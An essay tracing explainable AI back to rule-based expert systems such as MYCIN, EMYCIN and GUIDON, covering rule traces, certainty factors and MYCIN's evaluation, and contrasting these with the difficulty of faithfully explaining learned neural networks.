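# Expert systems as the origin of explainable AI, and the difficulty of tracing learned systems

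## Rules, inference engines and what an explanation can report

An expert system is a computer program that gives specialist advice by applying explicit knowledge, usually if-then rules, to a particular case. American researchers built early ones in the 1960s and 1970s for jobs such as working out the structure of an unknown chemical or choosing an antibiotic, and companies took up the technique widely in the 1980s. Because people had written the rules, a user who wanted to know why the program needed a fact, or how it had reached a conclusion, could see the relevant rules on the screen. For that reason, Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020) call expert systems inherently explainable in *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*. In *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the builders of MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on infections, defined an expert system as one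 that could solve complex problems at an expert's level, was understandable, and could take in new knowledge easily.

Most AI systems now learn their behaviour from data, so they have no hand-written rules to display. Much of the work called explainable AI is meant to provide a substitute for those rules.

### A program with three rules

The two main parts of an expert system are a knowledge base, which holds facts and rules about the subject, and an inference engine, which chooses rules and applies them. Programmers keep the engine separate from the rules so that the same engine can be used for infections or car repair. Each rule has a premise after the "if" and a conclusion after the "then". This form is very old. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* mentions a collection of 20,000 to 30,000 Babylonian tablets, about a fifth of which contain if-then omens. According to one omen, if a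 man unknowingly steps on a lizard and kills it, he will get the better of his adversary.

Take a made-up program that advises people who preserve food in jars at home. Its knowledge base contains three rules.

- Rule 1: if the food is a plain vegetable, then the food is low in acid.
- Rule 2: if the food is low in acid and the jar will stand at room temperature, then the jar is high-risk.
- Rule 3: if the jar is high-risk, then heat it in a pressure canner (a heavy pot with a locking lid).

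An engine can run these rules in either direction. Forward chaining starts from the data. Suppose a cook enters that the food is a plain vegetable, such as green beans, and that the jar will be kept on a pantry shelf at room temperature. The first fact matches the premise of Rule 1, so the engine adds "the food is low in acid" to its store of facts. Both parts of Rule 2's premise are now true, so the engine adds "the jar is high-risk". That satisfies Rule 3, and the program prints its advice.

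Backward chaining starts from a goal, in this case determining whether the jar needs a pressure canner. The engine searches for a rule with that conclusion, finds Rule 3, and takes Rule 3's premise as its next goal. Rule 2 could establish that the jar is high-risk, but only if the food is low in acid, so the engine turns to Rule 1. No rule concludes that a food is a plain vegetable, so the program asks the cook. MYCIN worked mainly backward, and it needed so many facts from the physician that its builders sometimes called it an evidence-gathering program.

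Suppose the engine stores each goal as it goes along. For the jar of beans, backward chaining leaves this record:

| Goal | Needed for | Means of settling it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the jar need a pressure canner? | The cook's request | Rule 3 | Yes |
| Is the jar high-risk? | Rule 3 | Rule 2 | Yes |
| Is the food low in acid? | Rule 2 | Rule 1 | Yes |
| Is the food a plain vegetable? | Rule 1 | Question to the cook | Yes |
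| Will the jar stand at room temperature? | Rule 2 | Question to the cook | Yes |

This is a trace, a record of the steps a system took to reach a particular conclusion. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes a MYCIN record with the same kinds of entry, plus the reason whenever a rule failed. An expert system's explanation facility is the part that turns such a record into answers. A cook can follow the table upward from Rule 2 to Rule 3 to the original request to see why the storage temperature matters, or down to the two typed answers to check the advice.

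### Trace, justification and an account for the listener

The table is complete, but it doesn't explain why beans are risky. The bacterium that causes botulism grows in low-acid food sealed from the air, and its spores survive boiling water. A pressure canner gets hot enough to kill them. This explanation is a justification, meaning a reason why a rule is correct, as distinct from a record that the program used it. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) uses "justification" for the rationale behind the link that a rule makes between one statement and another.

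Whoever wrote Rule 2 presumably knew about the spores, but the knowledge base does not mention them, and the program gives the same advice without them. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. Knowledge that works but omits its supporting reasoning is called compiled knowledge. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) states that "shallow rules give shallow explanations".

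The omission does practical harm. If the jar program is given stewed beef, it never recommends a pressure canner, because Rule 1 covers only vegetables and the engine cannot establish that the food is low in acid. The trace records this failure accurately. A cook who knows about the spores will realise that beef, also low in acid, needs the same treatment, but one who has only the trace cannot tell. Clancey noted that experts can break a rule in an unusual case because they can reason about what justifies it. An inference engine would apply the Babylonian lizard rule like any other, and its trace would show no fault.

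Reasons can also be missing for the order of the steps. Southwick treats an account of a program's plan for solving a problem as a separate type of explanation, called strategic. In the jar program, the question about the food comes before the question about the shelf only because whoever wrote Rule 2 happened to put its clauses in that order.

Even a trace that includes every justification may not answer the reader's question. Kass and Finin (1988), in *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations*, retell the story of a priest who asked the imprisoned bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks. Sutton replied that he did it because that was where the money was. The priest presumably wanted to know why Sutton robbed at all, but Sutton explained why he chose banks. "Why a pressure canner?" is just as ambiguous. A cook who had planned to use the refrigerator needs to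 know that this jar will stand at room temperature. Someone who owns only a large saucepan needs to know about the spores, and a programmer hunting for a bug needs the rule numbers.

A plain trace gives all of these people the same explanation. Southwick counted this among its major shortcomings, and Chari and colleagues found that trace-based explanations typically did not account for the user's context. MYCIN's builders, looking back on its inadequate answers, reported in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that a simple question could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew, what information the program had about the patient, and what the two had already discussed. Kass and Finin proposed adding a user model, a stored description of what the particular user believes. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, asked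 for explanations that respond to the user's knowledge and goals, and for a facility that can try again when the user does not understand the first explanation.

An account can also suit its listener perfectly without being based on a trace. A programmer could write a friendly paragraph about botulism and attach it to Rule 2, to appear whenever a cook asks for help. Swartout called this canned text and noted that programmers can change the code without changing the text, so nothing guarantees that the two agree. The jar program has a trace, but it has no justification and no account suited to a particular listener.

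### What a learned system leaves behind

A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules a person wrote. Most current ones are neural networks, which are very large formulas arranged in layers of units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and makes a simple fixed adjustment to the total, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The results go to the next layer, and the last layer's numbers are the output. A network for the jars might take as inputs the food's pH, 5.5 (lower is more acidic), and the storage temperature, 20 degrees Celsius. A unit with weights 0.6 and −0.1 would compute 0.6 × 5.5 − 0.1 × 20 = 1.3 and pass on 1.3.

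A training program, rather than a person, sets a network's weights. It starts with arbitrary weights and runs the network on an example with a known correct answer. It then measures the error, calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce it, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. The program repeats these steps with more examples. This method is called gradient descent. As Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), people specify "how models learn, but not what they learn".

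A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word. It takes text in numerical form and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. To produce a sentence, a program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Chatbots work this way, usually after further training that makes their answers more useful.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers who have a network's weights can calculate its output for any input, measure every internal value exactly, and change any of those values. Researchers could also log every multiplication, which raises the question of why that log would not count as a trace.

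The jar program's record contains "the food is low in acid, by Rule 1". This is a proposition, a statement that a cook can check against the beans and find true or false. The cook can also dispute the wording of the rule behind it. The network's log contains "layer 2, unit 7: 1.3", which gives a number for a unit but not what the number represents. Ordinary training doesn't force units to match concepts. A unit may respond to several unrelated things, and a concept may be spread over many units. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the variables that matter in a network's computation, which they call features, are generally not units or weights. Researchers have to posit features and then look for them, much as physicists did with subatomic particles.

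The log of a large language model would also be impossibly long, but the bigger problem is that the same behaviour can have many valid explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), researchers trained a network with just two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Although they could inspect every weight, they found many different sub-networks that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of what the units in each one were computing.

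An expert system's trace is readable because it records the system's rules. A log of the machine instructions that carry out those rules would be no easier to read than a neural network's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a distinction from David Marr's 1982 work on information processing between the algorithm a machine follows and the implementation that carries it out. Programmers of expert systems wrote the algorithm themselves, whereas people studying a neural network start with the implementation and have to search for an algorithm. The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is Ayonrinde and Jaburi's name for the conjecture that there is an algorithm a human could understand. They argue that their field cannot succeed unless this conjecture is true.

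### Fidelity and faithfulness

One way around the unreadable log is to build a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the network, and to read the surrogate instead. How good an explanation it makes depends on which of two properties one measures. Fidelity is how often the surrogate gives the same output as the system it imitates:

fidelity = cases with the same output ÷ cases tested

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the computation that produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines both ideas in roughly these terms. Older writing can be confusing because Moore and Paris used "fidelity" for what researchers now generally call faithfulness.

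A surrogate can have perfect fidelity and no faithfulness. Suppose a network receives two facts about each jar, the kind of food and its pH. Training has left the weights on the kind of food at zero, so the output depends on pH alone. The network recommends a pressure canner if the pH is above 4.6 and boiling water otherwise. Someone builds a surrogate with a single rule, which recommends a pressure canner for vegetables and boiling water for everything else. They test both on 20 jars of beans and carrots and 20 jars of apples and plums. All the vegetables have a pH above 4.6 and all the fruit is below it, so the outputs agree on all 40 jars and fidelity is 100 per cent. Faithfulness is nil, because the surrogate relies entirely on the kind of food, which has no effect on the network's output. The test included no beans pickled in vinegar, for which the network would recommend boiling water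 and the surrogate a pressure canner.

A wider choice of jars would have helped in that case, but it does not always help. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) constructs two networks, one with internal feedback and one that only passes signals forward, whose outputs follow exactly the same law at the moment they respond, so no number of trials on inputs and outputs can tell them apart. Recording from a single internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

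Mistaking a surrogate model's rule for the original model's can have serious consequences. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of them use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Both factors correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could imitate such a model fairly well with a rule about race, and a judge who read the rule would misunderstand how the model worked. The problem persists when one language model stands in for another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that agreement in predictions does not imply agreement about which parts of the input mattered.

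Testing for faithfulness therefore means looking at the intermediate steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation as faithful, over a given range of inputs, to the extent that its values for each layer closely match the network's own. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness because people who could judge would already understand the model. They expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since an explanation is an approximation and loses information, so they want researchers to measure faithfulness by degrees.

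The old traces never needed such a test, because the rules shown on the screen were the rules that had run. Despite his criticism, Swartout granted that explanations produced directly from a program's code are certain to be consistent with it. A learned system has no readable statements, no named steps between them, and no such certainty about later explanations of it. Which of these can researchers recover, and how?

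## MYCIN: how a debugging command became an explanation facility

Researchers at Stanford University began MYCIN in the early 1970s for physicians who had to choose an antibiotic before a laboratory could identify the bacterium. A specimen might show growth within 12 hours, but firm identification took 24 to 48 hours or more. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) justified the choice of subject with an estimate that one in four Americans had received penicillin in a recent year and that almost 90 per cent of those prescriptions were unnecessary.

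They also listed explanation among the demands that had shaped the project from the start. They did not want MYCIN to be a "black box", and called this perhaps the main reason for using symbolic rules rather than statistics. But nine years later, two of the three, Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, wrote that explanation had been an early goal but not a primary focus of the original plan. In the same chapter of their 1984 book on MYCIN, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, they said they could no longer recall when anyone first stated the idea. The later account is easier to believe because it fits the order in which the parts of the program appeared.

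### From RULE to WHY

MYCIN's explanation facility began as a debugging aid. The program asked a question only when it was trying a rule that needed the answer, so a programmer puzzled by a question wanted to see that rule. Shortliffe, then a doctoral student, added a command called RULE that printed it in LISP, the project's programming language. At their weekly meetings, the researchers agreed that the same display in English would give a physician a partial reason for the question, and they built a translator. When the first journal article on MYCIN appeared in 1973, displaying the current rule was the only kind of explanation the program could give.

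At about the same time, G. Anthony Gorry of MIT published an essay that Buchanan and Shortliffe came to consider a landmark. Gorry's group had written a program that advised on acute kidney failure using decision analysis, a method that weighs how likely each outcome is against how good or bad it would be. The program made good decisions, but Gorry thought the method could not be the sole basis of a clinical adviser. He wanted researchers to work on explanation, among other problems. In the passage Buchanan and Shortliffe quote, he argued that if experts were to use and improve a program directly, it had to give its reasons in terms a physician could understand. It also had to identify the steps and facts behind a deduction, so that an expert could correct any that were wrong.

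Gorry wanted explanation mainly so that experts could repair the program. RULE was inadequate for this because it showed only one rule, without the steps before or after it. Randall Davis, who joined the project around this time, renamed the command WHY and let the user repeat it. Each WHY showed the reason for the previous step, until the user reached the program's overall goal. He also added HOW, which worked in the other direction and showed what a step was based on. Explanation was one of the main topics of the second journal article, published in 1975.

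Davis did this work as part of TEIRESIAS, his thesis program, which helped medical experts correct MYCIN's rules in the middle of a case. An expert who disagreed with a conclusion had to find the faulty rule, or notice that one was missing, and supply a new rule. The case then provided a check on the new rule. Van Melle points out in *The Structure of the MYCIN System* that a rule meant to fix an error must at least apply to the current patient, so every part of its premise has to be true of that patient. TEIRESIAS was close to what Gorry had asked for, but it did not end experts' dependence on programmers. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the 1984 book, attempts to reduce that dependence were largely unsuccessful, and the more complex the subject, the less time experts seemed able to spend.

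By then Buchanan and Shortliffe had five overlapping reasons for wanting a system to explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. People have to understand what is in a knowledge base before they can use or maintain it. Programmers need to debug it because they build it bit by bit. Users who learn something from a session are likely to come back, and users who found the reasoning sensible on several test cases will more readily accept advice on a new one. Persuasion matters because physicians, who are morally and legally responsible for what they prescribe, need to understand a recommendation well enough to justify it.

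These aims can conflict, since an explanation that exposes a mistake helps someone debugging the program but hinders someone trying to persuade a physician. MYCIN could use the same display for both purposes because it generated the display from the rules it had run.

### How MYCIN put an answer together

MYCIN's programmers wrote English phrases for the parts of its rules, rather than a separate explanation for each of the roughly 500 rules the knowledge base eventually held. Scott and colleagues describe a library of 60 building blocks, called primitives, from which programmers composed the rules. For instance, one clause in Rule 009 is `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)`. SAME tests whether an attribute of an object has a given value. Here the object, CNTXT, is a bacterium, and the attribute, GRAM, is its gram stain, a dye test that divides bacteria into two broad classes. GRAMNEG is one of the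 two results. The programmers gave SAME an English pattern with blanks and wrote a phrase for each term that could fill them, so the program could print that the gram stain of the organism is gramneg.

A new rule made of the same parts needed no new text. The templates also made the rules searchable. To find every rule that could identify a bacterium as *Neisseria*, the program searched the rules that draw conclusions about identity for those with *Neisseria* in the value slot.

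Translation gives the content of a rule but not its place in a consultation. For that, MYCIN kept a trace like the one for the jar of beans, which its builders called a history tree. Each new goal went one level below the goal whose rule had raised it. Scott and colleagues show part of such a tree for a bacterium found in a patient's blood. In simplified form, it looks like this:

- Goal: the identity of the bacterium. Rule 009 failed and Rule 003 succeeded.
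  - Goal: its gram stain. MYCIN asked question 11.
  - Goal: its category. Rule 037 succeeded.
    - Goal: whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. MYCIN asked question 15.

Suppose question 15 of a consultation asks where the patient was infected, and the physician types WHY instead of answering. MYCIN restates this as a full question about why the location matters, which was simpler to program than analyzing what the physician meant. It then moves one level up the tree and replies that the answer will help determine the bacterium's category.

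Below that, MYCIN prints Rule 037, separating the conditions already established from the one still to be determined. The established conditions are that the bacterium is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, meaning it can grow with or without oxygen. If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the bacterium belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*, and weak evidence (0.1) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

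Entering WHY again moves the explanation up another level. The category matters because Rule 003 uses it to identify the bacterium. The rule compares the bacterium with the members of its category and proposes each one that matches, with a strength of 0.9.

The physician goes down the tree by typing HOW and the number of a line in the explanation. If the line says that the bacterium is facultative, MYCIN cites Rule 027, which gave evidence of 0.8 that it is facultative and 0.2 that it is anaerobic (grows without oxygen). If the line gives the gram stain, MYCIN replies "You said so" and refers to question 11. If the physician asks HOW about something not yet determined, MYCIN finds the rules it would use to determine it.

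After the consultation, the physician could type questions in ordinary English, though MYCIN could process very little of the language. It used a dictionary of about 1,400 words and about 50 sentence patterns to sort each question by type, then passed the question to a "specialist", a piece of code that could give only one kind of explanation. For example, one specialist reported how MYCIN had reached a conclusion, and another reported how it had used a fact.

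Questions about why something had not happened were harder, because the tree kept no history of rules that MYCIN had not tried. In one session a physician asked why the program had ruled out *Streptococcus*. The specialist searched the knowledge base for rules that could have reached that conclusion and found only Rule 033. Its second clause required a spherical bacterium, and MYCIN had already recorded this one as rod-shaped, so it had never tried the rule. In another answer, MYCIN reported that it had skipped Rule 112 to avoid going in a circle. Rule 112 needed the bacterium's identity to establish its category, but the program was looking for the category only to help find the identity, a search it had begun several steps earlier.

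These last answers depend on how the inference engine works as well as on the rules. Scott and colleagues wrote their own knowledge of the engine into each specialist by hand, rather than trying to make the program read the engine's code. A programmer who changed the engine would therefore have had to remember to update the specialists too, which is the same weakness Swartout found in canned text.

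MYCIN did some of its work without rules. The procedure for choosing drugs was originally ordinary LISP code, which the explanation routines could not use, and Clancey took on the job of converting it into rules that they could. The team also adapted the code for calculating doses so that MYCIN could explain the results.

### What 0.8 meant

The numbers in these explanations are certainty factors, which run from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). MYCIN's builders invented them because the physicians who supplied the rules kept using phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". All but about 60 of the 500 rules had one. Physicians could also attach one to an answer they were unsure of.

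To continue the example, suppose the physician answers that the patient caught the infection outside hospital, and has no doubt about that, the stain or the shape. These three clauses of Rule 037 have a certainty of 1, and the clause about oxygen has 0.8. MYCIN takes the weakest clause as the certainty of the whole premise and multiplies it by the certainty factor of the rule:

min(1, 1, 0.8, 1) × 0.8 = 0.64

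So MYCIN believes at 0.64 that the bacterium belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. The same rule supports *Pseudomonas* at only 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

Often several rules support the same conclusion. If X and Y are the certainties that two rules give it, and both are positive, *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives the combined value as

X + Y(1 − X)

Each new rule moves the total part of the remaining distance to 1, and the order of the rules doesn't affect the final total. If another rule supported the same family at 0.5, the total would rise from 0.64 to 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.82.

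Conflicting evidence gave more trouble. MYCIN originally totalled the evidence for a conclusion, totalled the evidence against it, and subtracted. Eight or nine moderately strong rules could bring the favourable total to 0.999, and then a single contrary rule at 0.8 would cut the result to 0.199. MYCIN ignored anything that did not exceed 0.2, a threshold its builders had added to spare physicians pointless questions, so one rule could wipe out all the others. In about 1977 William van Melle changed the formula for evidence of opposite signs to

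(X + Y) ÷ (1 − min(|X|, |Y|))

where the bars mean that the minus sign is ignored. The same evidence now gives 0.199 ÷ 0.2, or just over 0.99.

Certainty factors are not probabilities, so 0.64 does not mean a 64 per cent chance. In one printed answer, MYCIN rated the identity of a single bacterium as *E. coli* at 0.74 and *Bacteroides* at 0.7, followed by weaker candidates. The probabilities of rival identities cannot add up to more than 1, but these two ratings alone add up to 1.44.

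What the builders asked their experts was how much more strongly they believed a conclusion once they knew the premise was true. In terms of probability, for evidence in favour, this is roughly

(P(h|e) − P(h)) ÷ (1 − P(h))

where P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis beforehand and P(h|e) its probability given the evidence. Adams, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, showed that a measure of change can rank diagnoses wrongly. Suppose that evidence raises one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and another from 0.2 to 0.8. The first is still the more probable, but its certainty factor is 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5, while that of the second is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75.

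The experts also let the danger of a disease affect the number. Several organisms can infect a burned patient, but *Pseudomonas* often kills and resists most common antibiotics, so they gave it extra weight to make sure MYCIN considered treating it. *Major Lessons from This Work* concludes that certainty factors are better thought of as measures of how important it is to act on a conclusion, and acknowledges that an attempt to justify them with probability theory was flawed.

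As a result, a physician who read "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" could not tell whether the disease was likely or merely too dangerous to miss. The word "known" could also mislead. In a consultation that van Melle reproduces, MYCIN reported having established that an organism's identity was "known". The physician asked HOW and learned that a rule had suggested a type of *Streptococcus* with a certainty factor of 0.29, which was presumably enough because it was above 0.2.

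MYCIN's advice suffered little from any of this. It only had to pick a group of leading candidates to treat, not a single diagnosis, and tests showed that its rules did not depend on precise values, so a rule writer could ignore the difference between 0.7 and 0.8. Adams suggested that MYCIN's arithmetic caused few problems because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, and warned that it might cause more in other fields. Certainty factors nevertheless became the standard way of handling uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to the encyclopedia article *The Certainty-Factor Model*. Shortliffe himself later helped make the case for replacing them with belief networks, which represent the links between uncertain facts within ordinary probability theory. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman found that many of the limitations disappear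 in these networks.

### Good advice that nobody used

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, published in 1979 by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, reports the MYCIN team's test of the program's advice on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. The team gave written summaries of the cases to five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident (a physician still in training) and a medical student, and entered the same summaries into MYCIN. Together with the treatment each patient had actually received, this gave ten prescriptions per case.

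Eight meningitis experts from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written which or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. An expert could rate a prescription as equivalent to his or her own choice, as an acceptable alternative, or as not acceptable. Either of the first two counted as acceptable in the results:

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most experts, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable cause |
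|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment given at the hospital | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first, but only two ratings ahead of the best specialist. A significance test showed that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, but it did not establish that MYCIN was better than the specialists. The experts disagreed among themselves. In all three cases where MYCIN did not win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin and at least half of the experts wanted two drugs. The hospital's own physicians tended to prescribe too much. In six of the eight cases where they used two or three drugs, one drug or none would have been enough.

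Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases were few, but said the experts could not have been expected to assess many more. Cases from real patients also could not test how the program handled nonsensical input. The computer scientist John McCarthy once told MYCIN that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, which surrounds a fetus, and the program accepted the answer.

The study supports the claim that MYCIN gave specialist-level advice on a narrow task. It provides no evidence about the quality of MYCIN's explanations, because the experts saw prescriptions in a standard format without the reasons behind them.

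In a questionnaire reported in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate 15 statements about what a medical advice program should be able to do, on a scale from −2 for unimportant to +2 for important. The ability to explain its decisions ranked first, averaging 1.42. Being portable and available at any time averaged 1.14. The physicians did not insist on perfection. Never making an incorrect diagnosis averaged −0.45, and never making an error in planning treatment averaged −0.25. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate.

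The questionnaire cannot prove that much. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 were Stanford faculty and affiliated physicians, 41 per cent of the 149 asked. Teach and Shortliffe write that they cannot generalise with certainty to physicians nationally, but also that they see no reason to expect very different results from a national survey. More fundamentally, the physicians were reporting what they thought they would want from such programs, and few could have had the chance to use one routinely.

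MYCIN itself could not show whether explanations changed what physicians did, because it never went into routine use. Its builders intended to test it on hospital wards but never did. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* explains that they expected physicians to reject it for mundane reasons. Most physicians seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, a physician had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions, many about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the shared computer was busy, a consultation could take half an hour or even an hour.

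There were other reasons too. Two of the project's infectious-disease experts were leaving Stanford, money for extending the knowledge base was hard to find, and the researchers had become more interested in building a new program without MYCIN's design flaws. They stopped active work on MYCIN in 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made its knowledge badly out of date.

MYCIN's builders began work on their next medical program, ONCOCIN, by studying how a cancer clinic worked. ONCOCIN helped physicians manage chemotherapy. They entered data on a screen that looked like the paper form they would otherwise have filled in, which took five to seven minutes. The clinic began limited use of the program in May 1981. Through the 1970s, the builders had believed that physicians rejected purely statistical programs largely because those programs gave no explanations. MYCIN's fate suggests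 that explanations were not enough to win physicians over. Shortliffe titled an editorial on the subject "Good Advice is Not Enough".

### How far MYCIN was the origin

Some programs could explain their own behaviour before MYCIN. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, moved simulated blocks in response to typed English. When a user asked why it had made a move, it answered with the goal the move had served, which is nearly what WHY does. *Major Lessons from This Work* mentions two other predecessors. PARRY, Kenneth Colby's simulation of a paranoid patient, could display selected steps of its processing to both its designers and casual users. DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program that worked out chemical structures, had a component that could show where its predictions came from.

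The display explained DENDRAL's work to its designers but not to its users. The chapter says the designers used it only for debugging, and compares the program's dealings with its users to those of a hired gun, who is given a target and takes no questions. INTERNIST, a University of Pittsburgh program for diagnosis in internal medicine, contained a great deal of explicit medical knowledge, but in 1982 its own developers listed an inability to explain its reasoning among its deficiencies. Chari and colleagues are therefore too generous in describing expert systems as inherently explainable, because programmers still had to build a way to display the explicit knowledge.

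The case for MYCIN as the origin of explainable AI is strongest if it covers only explanations that are meant for the person taking the advice and generated from the same rules as the advice. SHRDLU explained its actions in a toy world, whereas MYCIN's users would have had to use its explanations to decide whether to treat a patient.

MYCIN also had more influence on later systems because its explanation facility could be separated from its medical knowledge. The translator, the history tree and the specialists worked on any rules written in the right form. The Stanford group removed the rules about infections and kept the rest as EMYCIN ("essential MYCIN"), a shell, or expert system with an empty knowledge base for others to fill. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the explanation features went into EMYCIN and stayed there almost unchanged. Developers used EMYCIN to build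 PUFF, which interpreted lung function tests, and SACON, which advised engineers on analysing structures.

EMYCIN worked best when the task was to explain a single set of data by choosing from a fixed list of possibilities, as in diagnosis. The Stanford researchers abandoned it when building ONCOCIN, which needed tighter control over the order of its steps.

The WHY and HOW commands spread more widely than EMYCIN. By 1982 other researchers had described how to write them in Prolog, a logic programming language. In the 1980s companies sold similar shells, including Teknowledge's M.1 and Texas Instruments' Personal Consultant. A business could write rules about its own subject, and the shell included a facility for explaining them.

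This convenience helped rule traces become the usual form of explanation in expert systems. It also let developers offer explanations without thinking about what users needed to know, and caused traces without justifications to spread from medicine to other subjects.

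## GUIDON and NEOMYCIN: what students could not learn from the rules

William Clancey, one of MYCIN's builders, found out how much such traces left out when he tried to teach medicine from them. Soon after joining the project in 1975, he was puzzled by a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that he understood all the words but not why the rule was correct. He also wondered how anyone could say that MYCIN was reasoning if it did not understand the rule either.

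Tutoring tested whether MYCIN's rules held what the experts knew. If they did, a program should be able to use them to teach medical students. Clancey (1979) wrote his doctoral dissertation on GUIDON, a program built to do this. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) explains why it fell short.

### A tutor built on MYCIN

GUIDON taught students by discussing cases that MYCIN could solve. It supplied facts about the patient on request and compared the student's guesses with MYCIN's conclusions. About 200 tutoring rules controlled the conversation. Clancey kept them separate from the medical rules so that GUIDON could teach other subjects. He reports in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (1986) that it took about an hour to get the program teaching structural engineering from SACON's rules.

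GUIDON could use MYCIN's rules to guess what a student had in mind. In one case the patient had burns and a low white blood cell count, and the student suggested *Pseudomonas*. Both facts were evidence for that bacterium, but the low count was also evidence for *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, which the student had not mentioned. GUIDON therefore inferred that the student was thinking of the burns.

In another exchange, the student proposed *Neisseria* because the patient was 34. GUIDON replied that the patient's age was not evidence for *Neisseria*. This surprised Clancey, because MYCIN had a rule that named *Neisseria* as a possible cause in patients between 15 and 55. But the rule had other clauses, and MYCIN had not yet established them all. Since MYCIN had drawn no conclusion about the organism, GUIDON would have rejected any reason the student gave.

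GUIDON would have needed a record that age was the clause that suggested *Neisseria* to give the student credit. Another rule linked alcoholism to the bacterium *Diplococcus*. Its age clause required the patient to be over 17, but only to stop MYCIN from asking whether a child was an alcoholic. The inference engine tested both age clauses the same way, and nothing in the knowledge base recorded their different purposes.

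GUIDON also inherited MYCIN's explanation facility, and Clancey was surprised by how little it helped students. He sorted the knowledge missing from the rules into support, structure and strategy.

### Missing reasons, categories and plans

Support is the justification for a rule. The tetracycline rule says not to prescribe the drug to a patient under eight. Clancey filled in the steps between the child's age and the advice:

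1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug binds to the growing bones, a process called chelation.
3. The child's teeth become permanently discoloured.
4. This is an undesirable change in the body.
5. Therefore, do not give the drug.

MYCIN's rule contained only the two ends of this chain. A physician who knows the middle can tell when to break the rule, since stained teeth are better than death from an untreated infection. In another of Clancey's examples, a type of meningitis caused by *Coccidioides* appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area, where it did not normally occur. Newspapers reported that freak winds had carried the organism from the San Joaquin Valley. Physicians who understood how people caught the disease could diagnose it in patients who had never visited the valley, but MYCIN could not have done so with its rules.

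Some rules could be explained without such a chain, by saying that the rule identified a bacterium by its laboratory properties, or that men do not become pregnant. The difficult rules were those that depended on a disease process.

Structure is the set of categories that organise the facts. MYCIN could identify *E. coli* as the cause of an infection, but its knowledge base did not record that *E. coli* was a bacterium. One of its rules linked a white blood cell count below 2.5 directly to three likely organisms. A physician would call the low count leukopenia and think of it as one of several conditions that weaken a patient's defences. MYCIN had no term for leukopenia, so a student could not see that this rule resembled others about weakened patients.

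A strategy is a plan for what to consider next. Some of MYCIN's strategy was implicit in the order of the clauses in its rules. Many rules required first that the infection be meningitis and then that the meningitis be bacterial, because the people who wrote them were working from general diseases to specific ones. MYCIN followed this order but could not explain it.

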